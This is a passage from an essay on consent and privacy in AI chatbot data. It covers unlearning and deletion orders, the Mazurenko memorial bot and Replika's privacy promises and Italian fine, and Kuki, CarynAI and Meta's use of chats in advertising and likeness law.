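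The apparent forgetting can also be easy to undo. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when engineers round a model's parameters to save memory, a routine step. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge remained before rounding and 83% after. This is probably because unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding cancelled the change. The experiments used small models, and newer methods may do better, but a company that claims to have unlearned a message should test the version it releases.

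Unlearning also requires the company to find the message. Anthropic and Google cut the link between a chat and the user's account at some stages, and a company that has done this may not know which text to remove. De-identification hides the woman's identity from reviewers but can make it impossible for her to withdraw. A company could solve this by keeping a separate, locked record that connects chats to accounts, used only for withdrawals, though that record would be a target for hackers.

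Even if a model perfectly unlearned a passage, the mathematician Andreas Thom might not be satisfied, because he is concerned about an idea, which may appear in many forms in his chats and in other people's work. Only retraining without his chats would reliably remove their contribution, and the model might still learn the idea from other sources.

### Whether deletion is proportionate

Destroying a model used by hundreds of millions of people because one person withdrew consent would be excessive. If replacing it took one minute of each of 300 million users' time, they would lose five million hours in total. For a single withdrawal, it is more reasonable to delete the stored chat, block the model from repeating it and leave it out of future training.

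The case for deletion is much stronger if a company took chats from millions of people after promising not to. The harm is then widespread, and a fine may be less than the data was worth. If the company keeps the model, it keeps most of what it gained. Unlike Amazon's order, Everalbum's addresses this problem.

Companies could also keep part of their work after a deletion order. They mostly use chats late in training, so engineers could return to a version saved before the chats were used and repeat only the later stages with lawful data. That might take longer than OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update, but would be far cheaper than starting again.

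A regulator could therefore order the company to stop training on the data immediately, build a replacement from a clean version and retire the affected model by a fixed date, which would give hospitals or businesses that depend on it time to switch. The order would also have to cover later models built from the affected one or trained on its answers, because otherwise the company could keep benefiting from the data through a new model. Crisis Text Line's request to Loris covered only the data.

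This remedy depends on the company recording which chats went into which model and saving a version of the model before adding each new source of data. An inspector would need to check both, since a sworn statement is hard to verify from outside. Companies that cannot produce such records should have to go back to an even earlier version, because otherwise they would have a reason not to keep any.

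## Replika: from a dead friend's messages to a companion product

A speeding car killed Roman Mazurenko in Moscow on 28 November 2015. In 2016 his friend Eugenia Kuyda, who ran the San Francisco chatbot start-up Luka, used his text messages to create a chatbot that wrote as he had. Mazurenko could not object or try to withdraw, as a living user can. Luka went on to make Replika, an AI companion that launched in 2017 and had more than 20 million downloads by early 2023.

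### How the Roman bot worked

Kuyda asked Mazurenko's friends and relatives for their conversations with him. Ten of them, including his parents, contributed more than 8,000 lines of text. Kuyda also copied hundreds of her own exchanges with him from the messaging app Telegram. She left out what she considered too personal, as The MIT Press Reader's *Chatting With the Dead* also describes.

Luka's engineers had already trained a neural network on English text for a bot that recommended restaurants. They now trained a Russian one on more than 30 million lines of general text, then adapted it using roughly 8,000 lines written by Mazurenko and his correspondents. That was far too little to teach a network a language, but enough to give it some of his phrases. When somebody wrote to the bot, the software searched for a suitable reply among the lines Mazurenko had written. If it found none, it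 used generic Russian, so only a small share of its replies reflected his words.

This first version worked by retrieval, as Iruda later did, and could send a stranger a remark Mazurenko had made to a friend in private. It told one visitor that it was depressed and having trouble focusing, and it crudely dismissed Stampsy, the struggling start-up Mazurenko had run. Later in 2016, Luka switched to a generative version that could recombine fragments of his texts into new sentences. This made exact quotation less likely, but the bot could now attribute to him things he had never written.

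Kuyda announced the bot on Facebook on 24 May 2016. "He will reply like Roman would have," she wrote, in a post quoted by Oddity Central's *Russian Programmer “Ressurects” Deceased Best Friend as an AI Chatbot*. Anyone who downloaded Luka's app could talk to the bot in Russian or English, and Quartz reports that the company meant it to be open to people who had never met Roman. Several hundred people tried it, according to IBTimes UK's *Communicating from beyond the grave*.

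Mazurenko's friends and family disagreed about the bot. Sergey Fayfer, a friend who had contributed four years of messages, found it strange but said, according to Longreads, that "the phrases he speaks are really his". Mazurenko's mother, Victoria, was grateful for the bot and said it was helping her get to know her son better. His father found it hard to read replies from a program, especially when they were wrong. Four friends told Kuyda that the project disturbed them and refused to use the bot. Vasily Esmanov, who had worked with Mazurenko, wrote publicly that Kuyda had rushed the project and that Roman needed a memorial, but not this kind.

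### Who could have agreed

Mazurenko left no will, and there is no sign that he left instructions about his messages. Even the GDPR, which took effect two years later, does not protect data about the dead, although EU countries may make their own rules.

Friends believed he would have been delighted, and they had some evidence. In 2015 he had proposed a new kind of cemetery where trees would grow over the dead and a digital display would show their life stories. He argued that his customers cared more about preserving their "virtual identity" than about embalming. He would probably have welcomed some sort of digital memorial, but the proposal is much weaker evidence that he would have let strangers read what he wrote when he was depressed.

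A well-founded guess about a dead person's wishes can justify some uses of his messages, although it is not consent, because he agreed to nothing specific. If Kuyda had shared the bot only with the ten people who supplied the messages, such a guess would have been enough, since each of them would have seen little beyond what her friend had told his own circle. Putting the bot in a public app called for stronger evidence of what he wanted.

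His parents' approval alone could not supply this evidence. Relatives have a strong claim to decide how to mourn, but people tell their friends things they keep from their families. Victoria Mazurenko said there was much she hadn't known about her child. Learning it from the bot comforted her, but some of it may have been what he would least have wanted her to read.

Unlike Mazurenko, the friends could consent to the use of their own messages. Kuyda asked each of them, explained what she was trying to do and accepted that some people did not want to take part. Scatter Lab did none of this for the partners whose messages its users uploaded. But Fayfer could not consent on behalf of an old girlfriend or a business partner whom he and Mazurenko had discussed.

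The people who wrote to the finished bot needed protection too. Many told it that they missed Mazurenko, and one repeatedly described a difficult time at work. Some let Kuyda read their chats without names attached, and journalists later quoted a few. It is unclear whether everyone who shared a chat with Kuyda expected it to appear in the press.

A better arrangement would let people say while they are alive who may use their messages and for whom. If someone left no instructions, the people closest to them could keep the bot private, and each contributor could review the messages they supplied and withdraw them later. Withdrawing messages would have been easy with ten contributors and a database of sentences. It became harder once Luka moved to a generative model, because it is difficult to remove the influence of specific data from a trained model.

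### From a memorial to a product

Reading how people talked to the bot changed Kuyda's idea of what her company should make. She lost interest in restaurant recommendations and told Cool Hunting in 2016 that "we would love to build a friend for people". Replika was first planned as a cross between a diary and a personal assistant. It would ask its users questions, learn to copy the way they texted and perhaps remain after their deaths, as the Roman bot had after Mazurenko's. The product that followed is mainly a companion. *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision on Replika by the Garante, the Italian authority, describes a "virtual companion" that a user can set up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor.

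Mazurenko's story helped introduce Replika. The podcast page for Software Engineering Daily's *Bot Memorial with Eugenia Kuyda* presents the memorial bot and the upcoming product together. WNYC's *Talking to Myself* (2017) tells how Kuyda lost her friend, built the bot and heard from other bereaved people who wanted one, and concludes, "And Replika was born." In VRrOOm's *Why Die, When You Can Live Forever In A Hard Drive?*, Kuyda says that texting with the bot and giving interviews about it became "a huge part of our work".

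Journalists chose to tell this story, and nothing suggests that Kuyda's grief was insincere. By the time of the VRrOOm article, she no longer wanted to talk about the bot. But the interviews also gave a small company publicity it could hardly have bought. Mazurenko's friends had contributed their messages to a memorial before there was a Replika to promote.

There is no public evidence that Luka trained Replika on Mazurenko's messages. As far as anyone can tell, Luka took only an idea and a story from him for the product. The complaint on his behalf is therefore weaker than that of the women whose sentences Iruda sent to strangers. It would be stronger if Luka had put his messages in a paid advertisement. Cases about advertising AI characters bear more directly on whether such use needs separate permission.

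### What Replika promises about conversations

Unlike the friend who died, Replika's users can read its privacy policy, so its maker, Luka, has less excuse for uncertainty about what they agreed to. Luka has repeatedly promised to keep their conversations out of its marketing. It told the Garante so in March 2023, and Mozilla's review *Replika* (2024) found that the privacy policy in February 2024 promised not to use "any content of your Replika conversations" for marketing or advertising.

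Mozilla welcomed this but noticed that the same policy allowed the company to use chats for other purposes it classed as legitimate interests, including developing its "business and marketing strategies". The reviewers also could not tell how much of people's intimate conversation went into training, and wanted Luka to get explicit consent before training on sensitive chats.

The two statements are compatible if "marketing" in the promise means only showing or targeting advertisements. Suppose Luka analysed its users' chats, found that many users had recently divorced, and then bought advertisements aimed at divorced men. Luka would have used private conversations to plan its marketing without quoting anyone or targeting anyone based on their own chats. Most users who read the promise would think it ruled this out.

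In a November 2026 copy of Replika's *Privacy Policy*, Luka still promises never to use conversation content for marketing, but also still lists "Messages and content" among the data it may use for a purpose that includes "Developing our business and marketing strategies". The policy's table groups seven categories of data with several activities, so users can't tell whether Luka uses messages for marketing strategy or only for some of the other activities. The company could remove the doubt by listing marketing strategy in a separate row that doesn't include messages.

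The policy is clearer about training than the one Mozilla read. Luka now says it takes users' feedback and "small portions" of their messages, anonymises them immediately and uses them to train its safety algorithms and improve the chatbot. It does not let outside companies train their models on the chats. But it relies on legitimate interest for its own training rather than the explicit consent Mozilla asked for.

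Other promises have changed or conflict with each other:

- A copy of the policy posted in Civile.it's *Replika* (2023) has a heading stating that the company neither rents nor sells users' information. The 2026 policy acknowledges that Luka "sells" some data in the broad sense used by American state laws. According to Replika's *Cookie Policy*, Meta, Google and the measurement company AppsFlyer receive details such as page visits and purchases, but no chat content. Europeans have to opt in to this, while Americans have to opt out.
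- Mozilla reported a promise that humans could not see users' conversations. Luka now allows human review where necessary to keep users safe, for example when a message suggests a crisis. There are good reasons for this, but it is a different promise.
- In Replika's listing in the app store run by Apple, in a copy from June 2026, the company told customers that their conversations were "not shared with any third parties". Under its privacy policy, it sends conversation data to outside providers of AI models, which generate replies. The policy restricts what those providers may do with the data, but the listing is simply wrong if it describes the same service.

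The rules on sensitive information are the least realistic part of the policy. Luka tells users not to mention their health anywhere in the service or provide other people's personal data. Yet it may ask new users about their relationships and what is on their minds, and the Garante found that it presented Replika as a way to reduce anxiety and improve emotional wellbeing. A woman who followed these rules could not tell her companion that she had miscarried, or that her partner had not told his parents about it.

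If she tells it anyway after seeing the notice, Luka treats her message as explicit consent to process the information. She would be agreeing by continuing to talk, much as people in distress "agreed" to Crisis Text Line's terms. She would also become solely responsible for making sure Colm received notice of the policy, and would have to tell Luka at once that she had mentioned him. Hardly anyone will do this, so the clause moves responsibility for Colm's privacy from Luka to her without protecting him.

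### What the advertisements sold

Luka presented Replika through the story of a bereaved friend, but in 2022 and 2023 it also ran sexual and romantic advertisements for the app. According to Mozilla, critics called the company's marketing "cringe at best, and predatory at worst" because it seemed to focus on lonely men looking for love.

The advertisements matched the product, which let paying users exchange sexual messages with their companions until early 2023. Luka switched the feature off after some people complained that the chatbot had become sexually aggressive. Some subscribers were heartbroken, so the company restored it for existing customers. Luka told the Garante that only users active on 1 February 2023 had access to sexual conversations.

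No source shows that the advertisements quoted users, and a copywriter could have invented every line, so the advertisements don't prove that Luka broke its promise about conversation content. But Luka did choose to advertise Replika as a sexual partner. Someone who had set one up as a confidant after a death might have been dismayed to see that, even if the advertisements used none of their messages.

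Users may also have helped shape the companion that the advertisements offered. Luka told the Garante that it improved its model with people's reactions to replies, including "love" and "offensive", and with short extracts from the conversations around them. If many users marked affectionate or flirtatious replies with "love", training could have made the companion more affectionate or flirtatious with everyone. Luka's advertising could then benefit from intimate conversations without reproducing any of them, and a promise not to use "content" for marketing would not clearly prevent this. Luka has not published anything showing how large any such effect on the companion was.

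### The Italian decision

The Garante blocked Replika in Italy on 2 February 2023, mainly because of the risks to children, and in June suspended the block on condition that Luka made changes. On 10 April 2025 it decided that Luka had broken the GDPR. It announced a €5 million fine on 19 May.

The Garante judged the service as it stood on the day of the block. In the privacy policy then in force, Luka stated that it processed users' data when this was necessary for the service, when they had consented or when the law otherwise allowed it. The company did not link any of these grounds to a particular use and gave no ground for developing its language model. It later told the Garante that it relied on contract for the conversations themselves and on legitimate interest for training. The supporting assessment it sent was undated and unsigned, and did not work through the three conditions for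 legitimate interest.

As in the ChatGPT case, the Garante found only that Luka had not identified its legal grounds in time. It accepted that a policy from February 2024 had corrected the fault, and put off deciding whether the grounds were valid.

Luka said it used no personal data to develop its model, because it removed names, addresses and other identifiers from the extracts and shuffled the extracts. Other companies make similar claims. Shuffling short extracts offers some protection, since it makes details from a long conversation harder to combine. But the messages were personal data when Luka selected them, and preparing them for training was itself a use that needed a legal ground.

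Luka published the notice only in English and gave a misleading account of data transfers to the United States. It also did not explain how long it kept data, distinguish between using messages to hold a conversation and using them to train the model, or state its legal basis for training on Italian users' chats.

Luka's failure to check users' ages was more basic. It said that Replika was for adults, but at sign-up it asked only for a name, email address and gender. Replika did not block users even if they told the chatbot they were children, and it could send them sexually explicit replies. Luka added an age check after the Garante's block, but in April 2025 the Garante found that people could change their date of birth after registering, and could get round a 24-hour wait by using a private browser window. It gave Luka 30 days to fix the remaining faults in its age checks and privacy notice.

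### Where the appeal and the training inquiry stand

Luka appealed. In May 2026 the Garante still described the case as pending on its website, and no judgment appears to have been published since. The Garante had meanwhile taken down its decision against OpenAI, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), after the court in Rome annulled it.

OpenAI's successful argument, that it had a recognised establishment in Ireland, looks weaker for Luka. Luka told the Garante in 2023 that it had an establishment in the Netherlands and therefore did not need to appoint a representative in the EU. But it gave no company name or address, and the Garante found no evidence that the establishment existed. Luka's 2026 policy names a representative under Article 27 of the GDPR, which requires one for companies with no EU establishment. This makes the Dutch claim harder to defend, though it does not prove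 where Luka's staff worked in 2023, and the appeal may rest on other grounds.

Alongside the fine, Insurance Journal (2025) reported a separate inquiry into how the model was trained. The Garante asked Luka what kinds of personal data it had used to develop the model, how it had assessed the risks and whether it had anonymised or pseudonymised the data. The answers could show whether extracts from intimate conversations were really anonymous when the model was trained on them. More than eighteen months later, the Garante does not appear to have announced a result.

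## AI characters in advertising: Kuki, CarynAI and the question of separate permission

Luka's promise about conversation content would not clearly stop the company from showing Replika's character in an advertisement. Another chatbot, Kuki, has already moved from private conversation into advertising. According to ICONIQ's *About Kuki’s Design and Technical Implementation*, Kuki exchanged more than a billion messages with an estimated 25 million people and modelled for the clothing retailer H&M on Instagram.

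Advertisers like computer-generated characters because they are cheap and easy to control. The technology site Built In reports that a post by Lil Miquela, a fictional 19-year-old robot with 2.6 million Instagram followers, costs about $9,000. A human influencer with at least a million followers might charge more than $250,000. Many of these characters mainly post pictures, but people had been talking to Kuki for years, and some had become attached to it. Whether those people have any claim over the use of Kuki in H&M's advertising depends partly on how much their chats contributed to the character.

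### How far users' chats shaped Kuki

Link (2020) reported in *How Human Can You Make a Chatbot?* that Kuki's creator, Steve Worswick, spent more than 15 years developing its dialogue. Kuki's replies are mostly handwritten in a scripting language called AIML, which matches patterns in a user's message to prepared answers. Travis Nelson of Pandorabots, the parent company of Kuki's owner ICONIQ, told Link that the software splits "I like tea" into a fixed part, "I like", and a variable part, "tea". It can then store the user's taste for tea and mention it later. This personalises Kuki's replies to that user, but ICONIQ states that a human supervisor must approve anything Kuki learns for all users.

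Users still influenced what the writers wrote. ICONIQ's staff analyse incoming messages with software and by hand before writing replies. *Anatomy of ALICE*, which describes an older AIML chatbot, explains one way to do this, called "Targeting". Software searches the chat logs for patterns that have no specific reply yet, and the chatbot's author writes one.

If 3,000 people told Kuki "My gran died" and got a vague remark about families, the software could flag the sentence, and Worswick might then write the reply "I'm sorry. What was she like?" The users would have shown him that Kuki needed something to say about grandmothers, but he would have chosen the words. Their influence would be similar to that of readers whose letters persuade a novelist to bring back a minor character.

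Other chatbots reuse much more of what their users say. Cleverbot stores what people say to it and reuses their sentences, as Iruda did with couples' private messages. Game Developer reports that Cleverbot's database holds 45 million lines and calls the result "a contradictory mash-up of random human chat". Kuki's makers wanted a consistent personality, so they had a good reason to keep users' sentences out. Nelson compared the work to writing a novel, in which a character's hair colour on page 10 has to be the same on page 215.

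ICONIQ also says it developed Kuki from "billions of production user conversations", which suggests that it relied more on users' chats. This claim is hard to reconcile with the company's other figures. A billion messages among 25 million people is 40 each, fewer than the 64 turns ICONIQ gives for an average session. The company may have counted messages as conversations, or included other chatbots on its parent's platform.

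ICONIQ was privately testing generative models trained on Kuki's conversations. With such a model, users' words could affect how Kuki talked without Worswick writing anything. ICONIQ does not connect these tests with the H&M campaign, so Kuki's writers and designers probably created most of the character in the advertisements.

ICONIQ (2021) told users in its ethical principles that it used conversations "primarily" for product improvements, would not share their data with third parties without explicit consent and would label any advertisements. Users could view and delete stored data, or choose an incognito mode that prevented their chats from being stored or used. These are good protections, although "primarily" leaves room for other purposes. Labelling an advertisement helps only the people who see it, and gives Kuki's users no say in whether the character sells clothes. In H&M's case,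 they had little to object to, because ICONIQ could supply pictures of Kuki without supplying any chats.

Selling and confiding overlapped much more closely than this in a retailer's Facebook Messenger chatbot that Nelson described to Link. The chatbot was meant to encourage shopping, but customers began telling it about body issues, and Pandorabots realised that the chatbot could not simply offer them jeans in reply. People will probably confide even more in an AI companion.

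### What the elevenfold rise measured

Meta, which owns Instagram, published a case study of the H&M campaign. Built In quotes its main result as an "11x increase in ad recall" over "ads with campaign video only". Ad recall measures whether people remember seeing an advertisement, not whether they liked the clothes or bought any. Mallikka, in *H&M in forefront of content revolution with AI virtual influencers*, writes instead that the advertisement "reached 11 times more people", but reach includes everyone who sees an advertisement, even those who forget it immediately.

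Mallikka also reports that the cost per person who remembered the advertisement fell by 91%. This may be the same increase in recall expressed differently. If H&M spent the same amount on both kinds of advertisement and 11 times as many people remembered the one with Kuki, the cost per person would fall by 1 − 1/11, or about 91%.

The multiple also doesn't show how many people remembered the advertisement. An elevenfold result would be 3.3 percentage points if the video alone raised recall by 0.3 points, but 33 points if the video raised it by 3. Meta's business pages sometimes give the increase in points. WhatsApp Business reports that a 2025 campaign for the stock-cube brand Knorr raised ad recall by 35.1 points but the intention to buy by only 3.5, and adds that such results are self-reported.

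The comparison also does not show that Kuki's years of conversation made the advertisement work. Viewers may have remembered it because a computer-generated model with eyes of two different colours was unusual. H&M could have tested this by comparing Kuki with a newly drawn character that nobody had talked to. If the new character had done equally well, the chats would have added nothing to the campaign. Novelty also tends to wear off, and Digiday (2025) reported that brands' demand for virtual influencers had declined that year.

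### H&M's paid doubles of human models

In spring 2025 H&M photographed 30 human models and used AI to make realistic doubles of them. According to Digiday's *H&M, Nike and other brands use AI to duplicate celebrities*, the company paid the models and let them keep the rights to their images. Some advertisements showed a model beside their double, with the model's comments on the experience. The article is sponsored content from the marketing trade fair DMEXCO and does not give the fees or contract terms.

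H&M needed each model's agreement because each double reproduced one recognisable person. Kuki did not reproduce anyone. Its writers contributed a great deal to its character and millions of users contributed a little, so it seems reasonable that H&M paid the models and not the users. Not paying users would be harder to defend if a company built a character from the chats of 30 people. The company could find and ask them about as easily as H&M could ask its models, and the character might depend on them nearly as much as a double depends on its model.

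### CarynAI

In May 2023, the influencer Caryn Marjorie, then 23, released CarynAI, a chatbot version of herself that charged users $1 a minute. Sternlicht (2023), in *The $1-a-minute ‘virtual girlfriend’ bot has seen a surge in users*, reported that Marjorie and the developers at Forever Voices had combined 2,000 hours of her YouTube videos with OpenAI's GPT-4. In the chatbot's first week of testing, 1,000 users spent $71,610, enough for about 72 minutes each.

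CarynAI's character came from public videos, and Marjorie had agreed to the imitation, but users supplied the private material. The Conversation reports that they quickly began confessing their innermost thoughts, some deeply troubling, and became increasingly sexually aggressive. CarynAI went along with this and sometimes started sexual conversations itself. Marjorie and Forever Voices said they had not expected this. Sternlicht was sceptical, since sexual conversation was an obvious attraction of a paid virtual girlfriend.

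Marjorie read many of the chat logs and found some too frightening to discuss. She had good reason to check what a chatbot with her name and voice was doing. But she was reading messages from men who thought they were confiding in software, and they may have been far more embarrassed by her reading them than by an engineer doing so.

It is unclear whether anyone trained a model on these conversations. The Conversation states that what people tell such imitations goes back into machine learning models, but this general claim does not show that it happened with CarynAI. The rules for business customers would probably have kept the chats out of OpenAI's training unless Forever Voices had agreed to share them, but would not have stopped Forever Voices from using the logs to adjust its own product.

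After police arrested the chief executive of Forever Voices for attempted arson, Marjorie sold the right to use her digital version to another start-up, BanterAI. Its CarynAI was meant to be friendly rather than romantic, but users became sexually aggressive again. Marjorie ended this version in early 2024 because she felt she had lost control of her AI persona. CarynAI's replies to people who described dark fantasies disturbed her most.

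Marjorie could sell permission to use her persona and later withdraw it, though Forever Voices kept its own version running for some time without her. The users had no such power. If BanterAI had trained the character on their confessions and then put it in an advertisement, BanterAI's contract with Marjorie would have covered her face and voice but not the users' contributions.

That example is hypothetical. A company could easily train a character on an identifiable user's private chats and then show it in an advertisement, but CarynAI, Kuki, Iruda and Replika are not documented cases of this.

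### The argument for separate permission

The argument that companies need separate permission has four premises:

1. Users disclosed things to a chatbot for a limited purpose, such as comfort or advice.
2. Their disclosures helped to form its character.
3. Advertising is a different purpose, with a different audience.
4. A company needs separate permission to use people's disclosures for a different purpose and audience.

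The argument concludes that a company needs separate permission to show the character in advertising. This does not quite follow, because the last premise is about using disclosures, not characters. The argument also has to assume that showing a character counts as using the disclosures that helped to form it. That is obviously true if the character repeats somebody's sentence, but much less obvious if a million chats have made its replies slightly warmer.

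A company could accept that users shared their messages for a limited purpose but deny that advertising violates that limit. It could argue that people restrict what happens to their secrets mainly because they fear exposure, and that an advertisement doesn't expose users if nobody can identify them from it.

Crisis Text Line is a good counterexample to this, since its texters could object to Loris even if nobody could identify them. But their objection was strong because customer service software had so little to do with why they texted. An advertisement that invites other lonely people to try a companion is closer to what the companion's users wanted from it. A sister or former partner may also recognise a user from a single phrase.

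If ten million users contributed equally to a character, each made one ten-millionth of the users' total contribution. Giving any one of them control over how the company advertises the character would be strange.

However, small contributions can add up to a large one. A bank that takes a penny from each of ten million customers has taken £100,000, and it can't excuse this by saying that none of them will miss a penny. Companies also value the combined conversations highly. Browning (2026) explains in *Stealing Hearts, and Data* that developers need new conversations to make AI companions more engaging and human-like, and design the companions to keep people talking. A company with that business model can hardly claim that the conversations contribute nothing.

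This reply supports protecting users as a group more than giving each of them a veto. If 99.99% of ten million users agreed to the advertising, the remaining 1,000 shouldn't be able to stop it, but the company could leave their chats out of the character. Each user's share of the training data can also vary widely. If engineers fine-tune a character's manner on 200 conversations from different users, each user supplies 0.5% of that data, which is 50,000 times an equal share among ten million users.

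Companies advertise their products, so anyone who uses a commercial chatbot should expect its maker to advertise it and show what it is like. A baker who improves a cake after listening to customers may likewise advertise the cake without asking their permission.

This argument is convincing when a company advertises its own chatbot, but less so when it hires the character out to advertise another company's products, as ICONIQ did when Kuki appeared in H&M's clothing advertisements. Someone who talks to a companion about being lonely may expect to see it in its own company's advertising, but has no particular reason to expect it to sell another company's clothes.

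Copyright protects a person's particular words, not their general way of writing. A novelist may imitate the speech rhythms of strangers overheard on a bus without paying them, and hardly anyone could write if this were forbidden.

But users can object to how the company obtained their style without claiming to own it. A therapist who modelled a character in an advertisement on a patient's way of talking would wrong the patient by breaking a confidence, even though the patient doesn't own that way of talking. A company that presents its chatbot as someone to confide in takes on some of the same responsibility, while one that offers help with spreadsheets takes on much less.

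These replies support a narrower conclusion than the original argument, which is that separate permission makes sense when a company could keep a user's disclosures out of the advertised character and still provide the service she wants. For a general-purpose model, separate permission would add almost nothing, because a company advertises any model it sells. A user who refused to let her chats contribute to an advertised model would in effect be refusing all training, and an ordinary training setting already covers that choice.

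### One advertisement in four versions

Suppose the woman who wrote about her miscarriage also talks to a chatbot at night. The company that makes the chatbot films an advertisement in which a tired person types a few words into a phone and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to explain it to anyone yet."

In one version, the reply comes from a general model that the company trained on public text and the chats of hundreds of millions of users. The reply is kind but ordinary, and no one, including her, could trace it to her. The company should have had proper permission to train on her chats, but it doesn't need separate permission to advertise the result.

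In another case, the company has tuned a companion on 40,000 conversations from its own app, many of them about grief. Much of the companion's patience now comes from bereaved users. A bereaved user whose chats were included has no strong individual claim, but she might reasonably dislike a company selling a manner learned from people like her. The company should tell users before tuning that it may advertise the character, and let them exclude their chats without losing the service. That would be enough for an advertisement for the app. If the company wanted to use the character to sell funeral insurance, it should tune it only on chats from people who had explicitly agreed to that.

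The case for permission is much stronger if the advertisement shows her own companion. She has named it Wren, taught it to call the hospital "the bad hotel" and asked it never to say that things happen for a reason. Most of this is probably in Wren's settings and saved memories, so the company can show Wren without training any model on her chats. Her share is much larger here, because nearly everything that distinguishes Wren from the standard companion came from her. Strangers would not recognise her, but her sister Ruth would if she had heard about the bad hotel. She would also see the companion she had confided in performing for an audience. The company should show her the finished advertisement and use it only if she agrees.

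In the last version, the person in the advertisement types, "I miscarried on Tuesday, at eleven weeks." The company is plainly using what she disclosed, so the objections about style and tiny shares do not apply. Leaving out her name would not be enough, because her partner's parents might see the advertisement and work out what happened. Where the GDPR applies, the company would almost certainly need her explicit consent, and that consent would not cover anything she had written about Colm.

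A company could avoid the problem in the last two versions by hiring a writer to invent a companion and a conversation. It would lose very little, since viewers could not tell the difference. This makes it hard to justify using a real user's companion or words without asking, even to advertise a useful service.

### What the law on likeness protects

The law already requires separate permission for some advertising, but mainly for the use of a person's name, face or voice. California's civil code forbids companies to knowingly use these in advertisements without the person's prior consent. In *Fraley v. Facebook*, a lawsuit filed in 2011, users relied on this rule to challenge advertisements called Sponsored Stories. If someone clicked "Like" on a company's page, Facebook could show their name and profile picture to their friends in a paid advertisement for the company.

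Facebook argued that users had consented through its terms. In December 2011 Judge Lucy Koh refused to dismiss the main claims. She accepted that ordinary users' endorsements could have economic value, partly because Facebook executives had described recommendations from friends as especially valuable to advertisers. Facebook agreed to a $20 million settlement, which the court approved in 2013. Users who filed valid claims were to receive $15 each.

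The settlement left undecided whether Facebook's terms amounted to consent. The case is still relevant to AI characters because users objected when Facebook turned their "Likes" into endorsements, even though the audience hardly changed, since their friends could often already see the "Likes". If that change in use can matter for a public click, it should matter at least as much for a private conversation. The comparison fails for a general model, however, because Facebook showed real people's names and faces.

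Snapchat's My Selfie feature uses photos of a user's face to generate AI images of them. Under the terms in September 2024, people who used the feature agreed that their likeness might appear, without payment, in personalised advertisements that only they could see. They could turn this off in the settings, but it was on by default.

Such an advertisement does not expose anyone to strangers, so it avoids one of the strongest objections to showing Wren in public. It still uses a person's face to sell things to that person, which is different from using it to make amusing pictures. Many people might not mind, but since Snapchat had to show users the feature anyway, it could have asked them about advertising at the same time instead of switching it on for them.

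Newer laws deal with digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated imitations of identifiable people. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people's names, images and voices, including simulations of their voices. A California law in force since January 2025 covers contract clauses that let a company use a person's digital replica for work the person would otherwise have done. Such a clause is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. The Korean regulator applied a similar standard to Scatter Lab when it decided that "new service development" was too vague to cover Iruda. New York has a similar law on contracts, and in 2025 it passed another requiring advertisers to disclose when they use certain synthetic performers.

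The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in April 2025, would give people a national right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. Neither the bill nor the state laws would clearly protect a person's writing style. The H&M models and Caryn Marjorie would have a claim if somebody copied them without permission, but the woman who created Wren probably would not, because Wren does not look or sound like her.

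Courts have sometimes protected people against imitation as well as literal copying. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled for the singer Bette Midler after she refused to take part in a Ford car commercial and Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The court limited its ruling to the deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. This shows that a person's manner can belong to them if an audience recognises it as theirs. But few people have a writing style the public would recognise, so the ruling would rarely help a chatbot user.

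Likeness law therefore helps least in the case of Wren, where the moral claim first becomes strong. Even in the last version of the advertisement, the law might not cover a quotation that appears without the woman's name, face or voice. Copyright could protect a longer message, but a chatbot's terms may already give the company a licence to use it.

A clear promise might protect her better. Luka, for example, says it will never use conversation content for marketing. If a company had made that promise, quoting her would break it, and American regulators could treat the breach as deception. Showing Wren would probably break it too, since the bad hotel came from her conversations. The promise would be much harder to apply to a character tuned on 40,000 people's chats. A company could remove the doubt by promising not to advertise any character it has tuned on private conversations unless the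 users have agreed.

### Choosing advertisements from AI chats

A company can use chats to target advertisements without putting the chatbot's character in them or showing strangers what the user wrote. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise the posts and advertisements they saw on its services, and began doing so on 16 December. Someone who chatted about hiking, for example, might see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, sexual orientation or political views to choose advertisements. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, users could adjust their advertising preferences but could not opt out of this use of their chats if they kept talking to Meta AI.

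Browning warns that the makers of AI companions can also share users' data with other companies for targeted advertising. Meta did not need to do this, because it runs both the chatbot and the advertising system.

Two of the objections to separate permission do not apply here. The user's share is not tiny, because her own conversation determines which advertisement she sees. She is also identifiable, because the company has to connect the conversation to her account to show her the advertisement. The reply that every product is advertised is irrelevant, since the company is not advertising the chatbot. In these respects, the case for asking permission is stronger than it is for a character tuned on thousands of people's chats, even though only she sees the result.

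Meta's exclusion of health topics would help the woman who miscarried if its software identified her message as being about health. But suppose she had asked Meta AI to compare prams two weeks earlier. Meta could treat that as an ordinary shopping question and use it to show her advertisements for prams. It might keep showing them after the miscarriage because it had excluded her message about it. Using that message to stop the advertisements would be kind, but it would also mean using her health information for advertising. A setting that kept all her chats out of advertising would avoid both problems.
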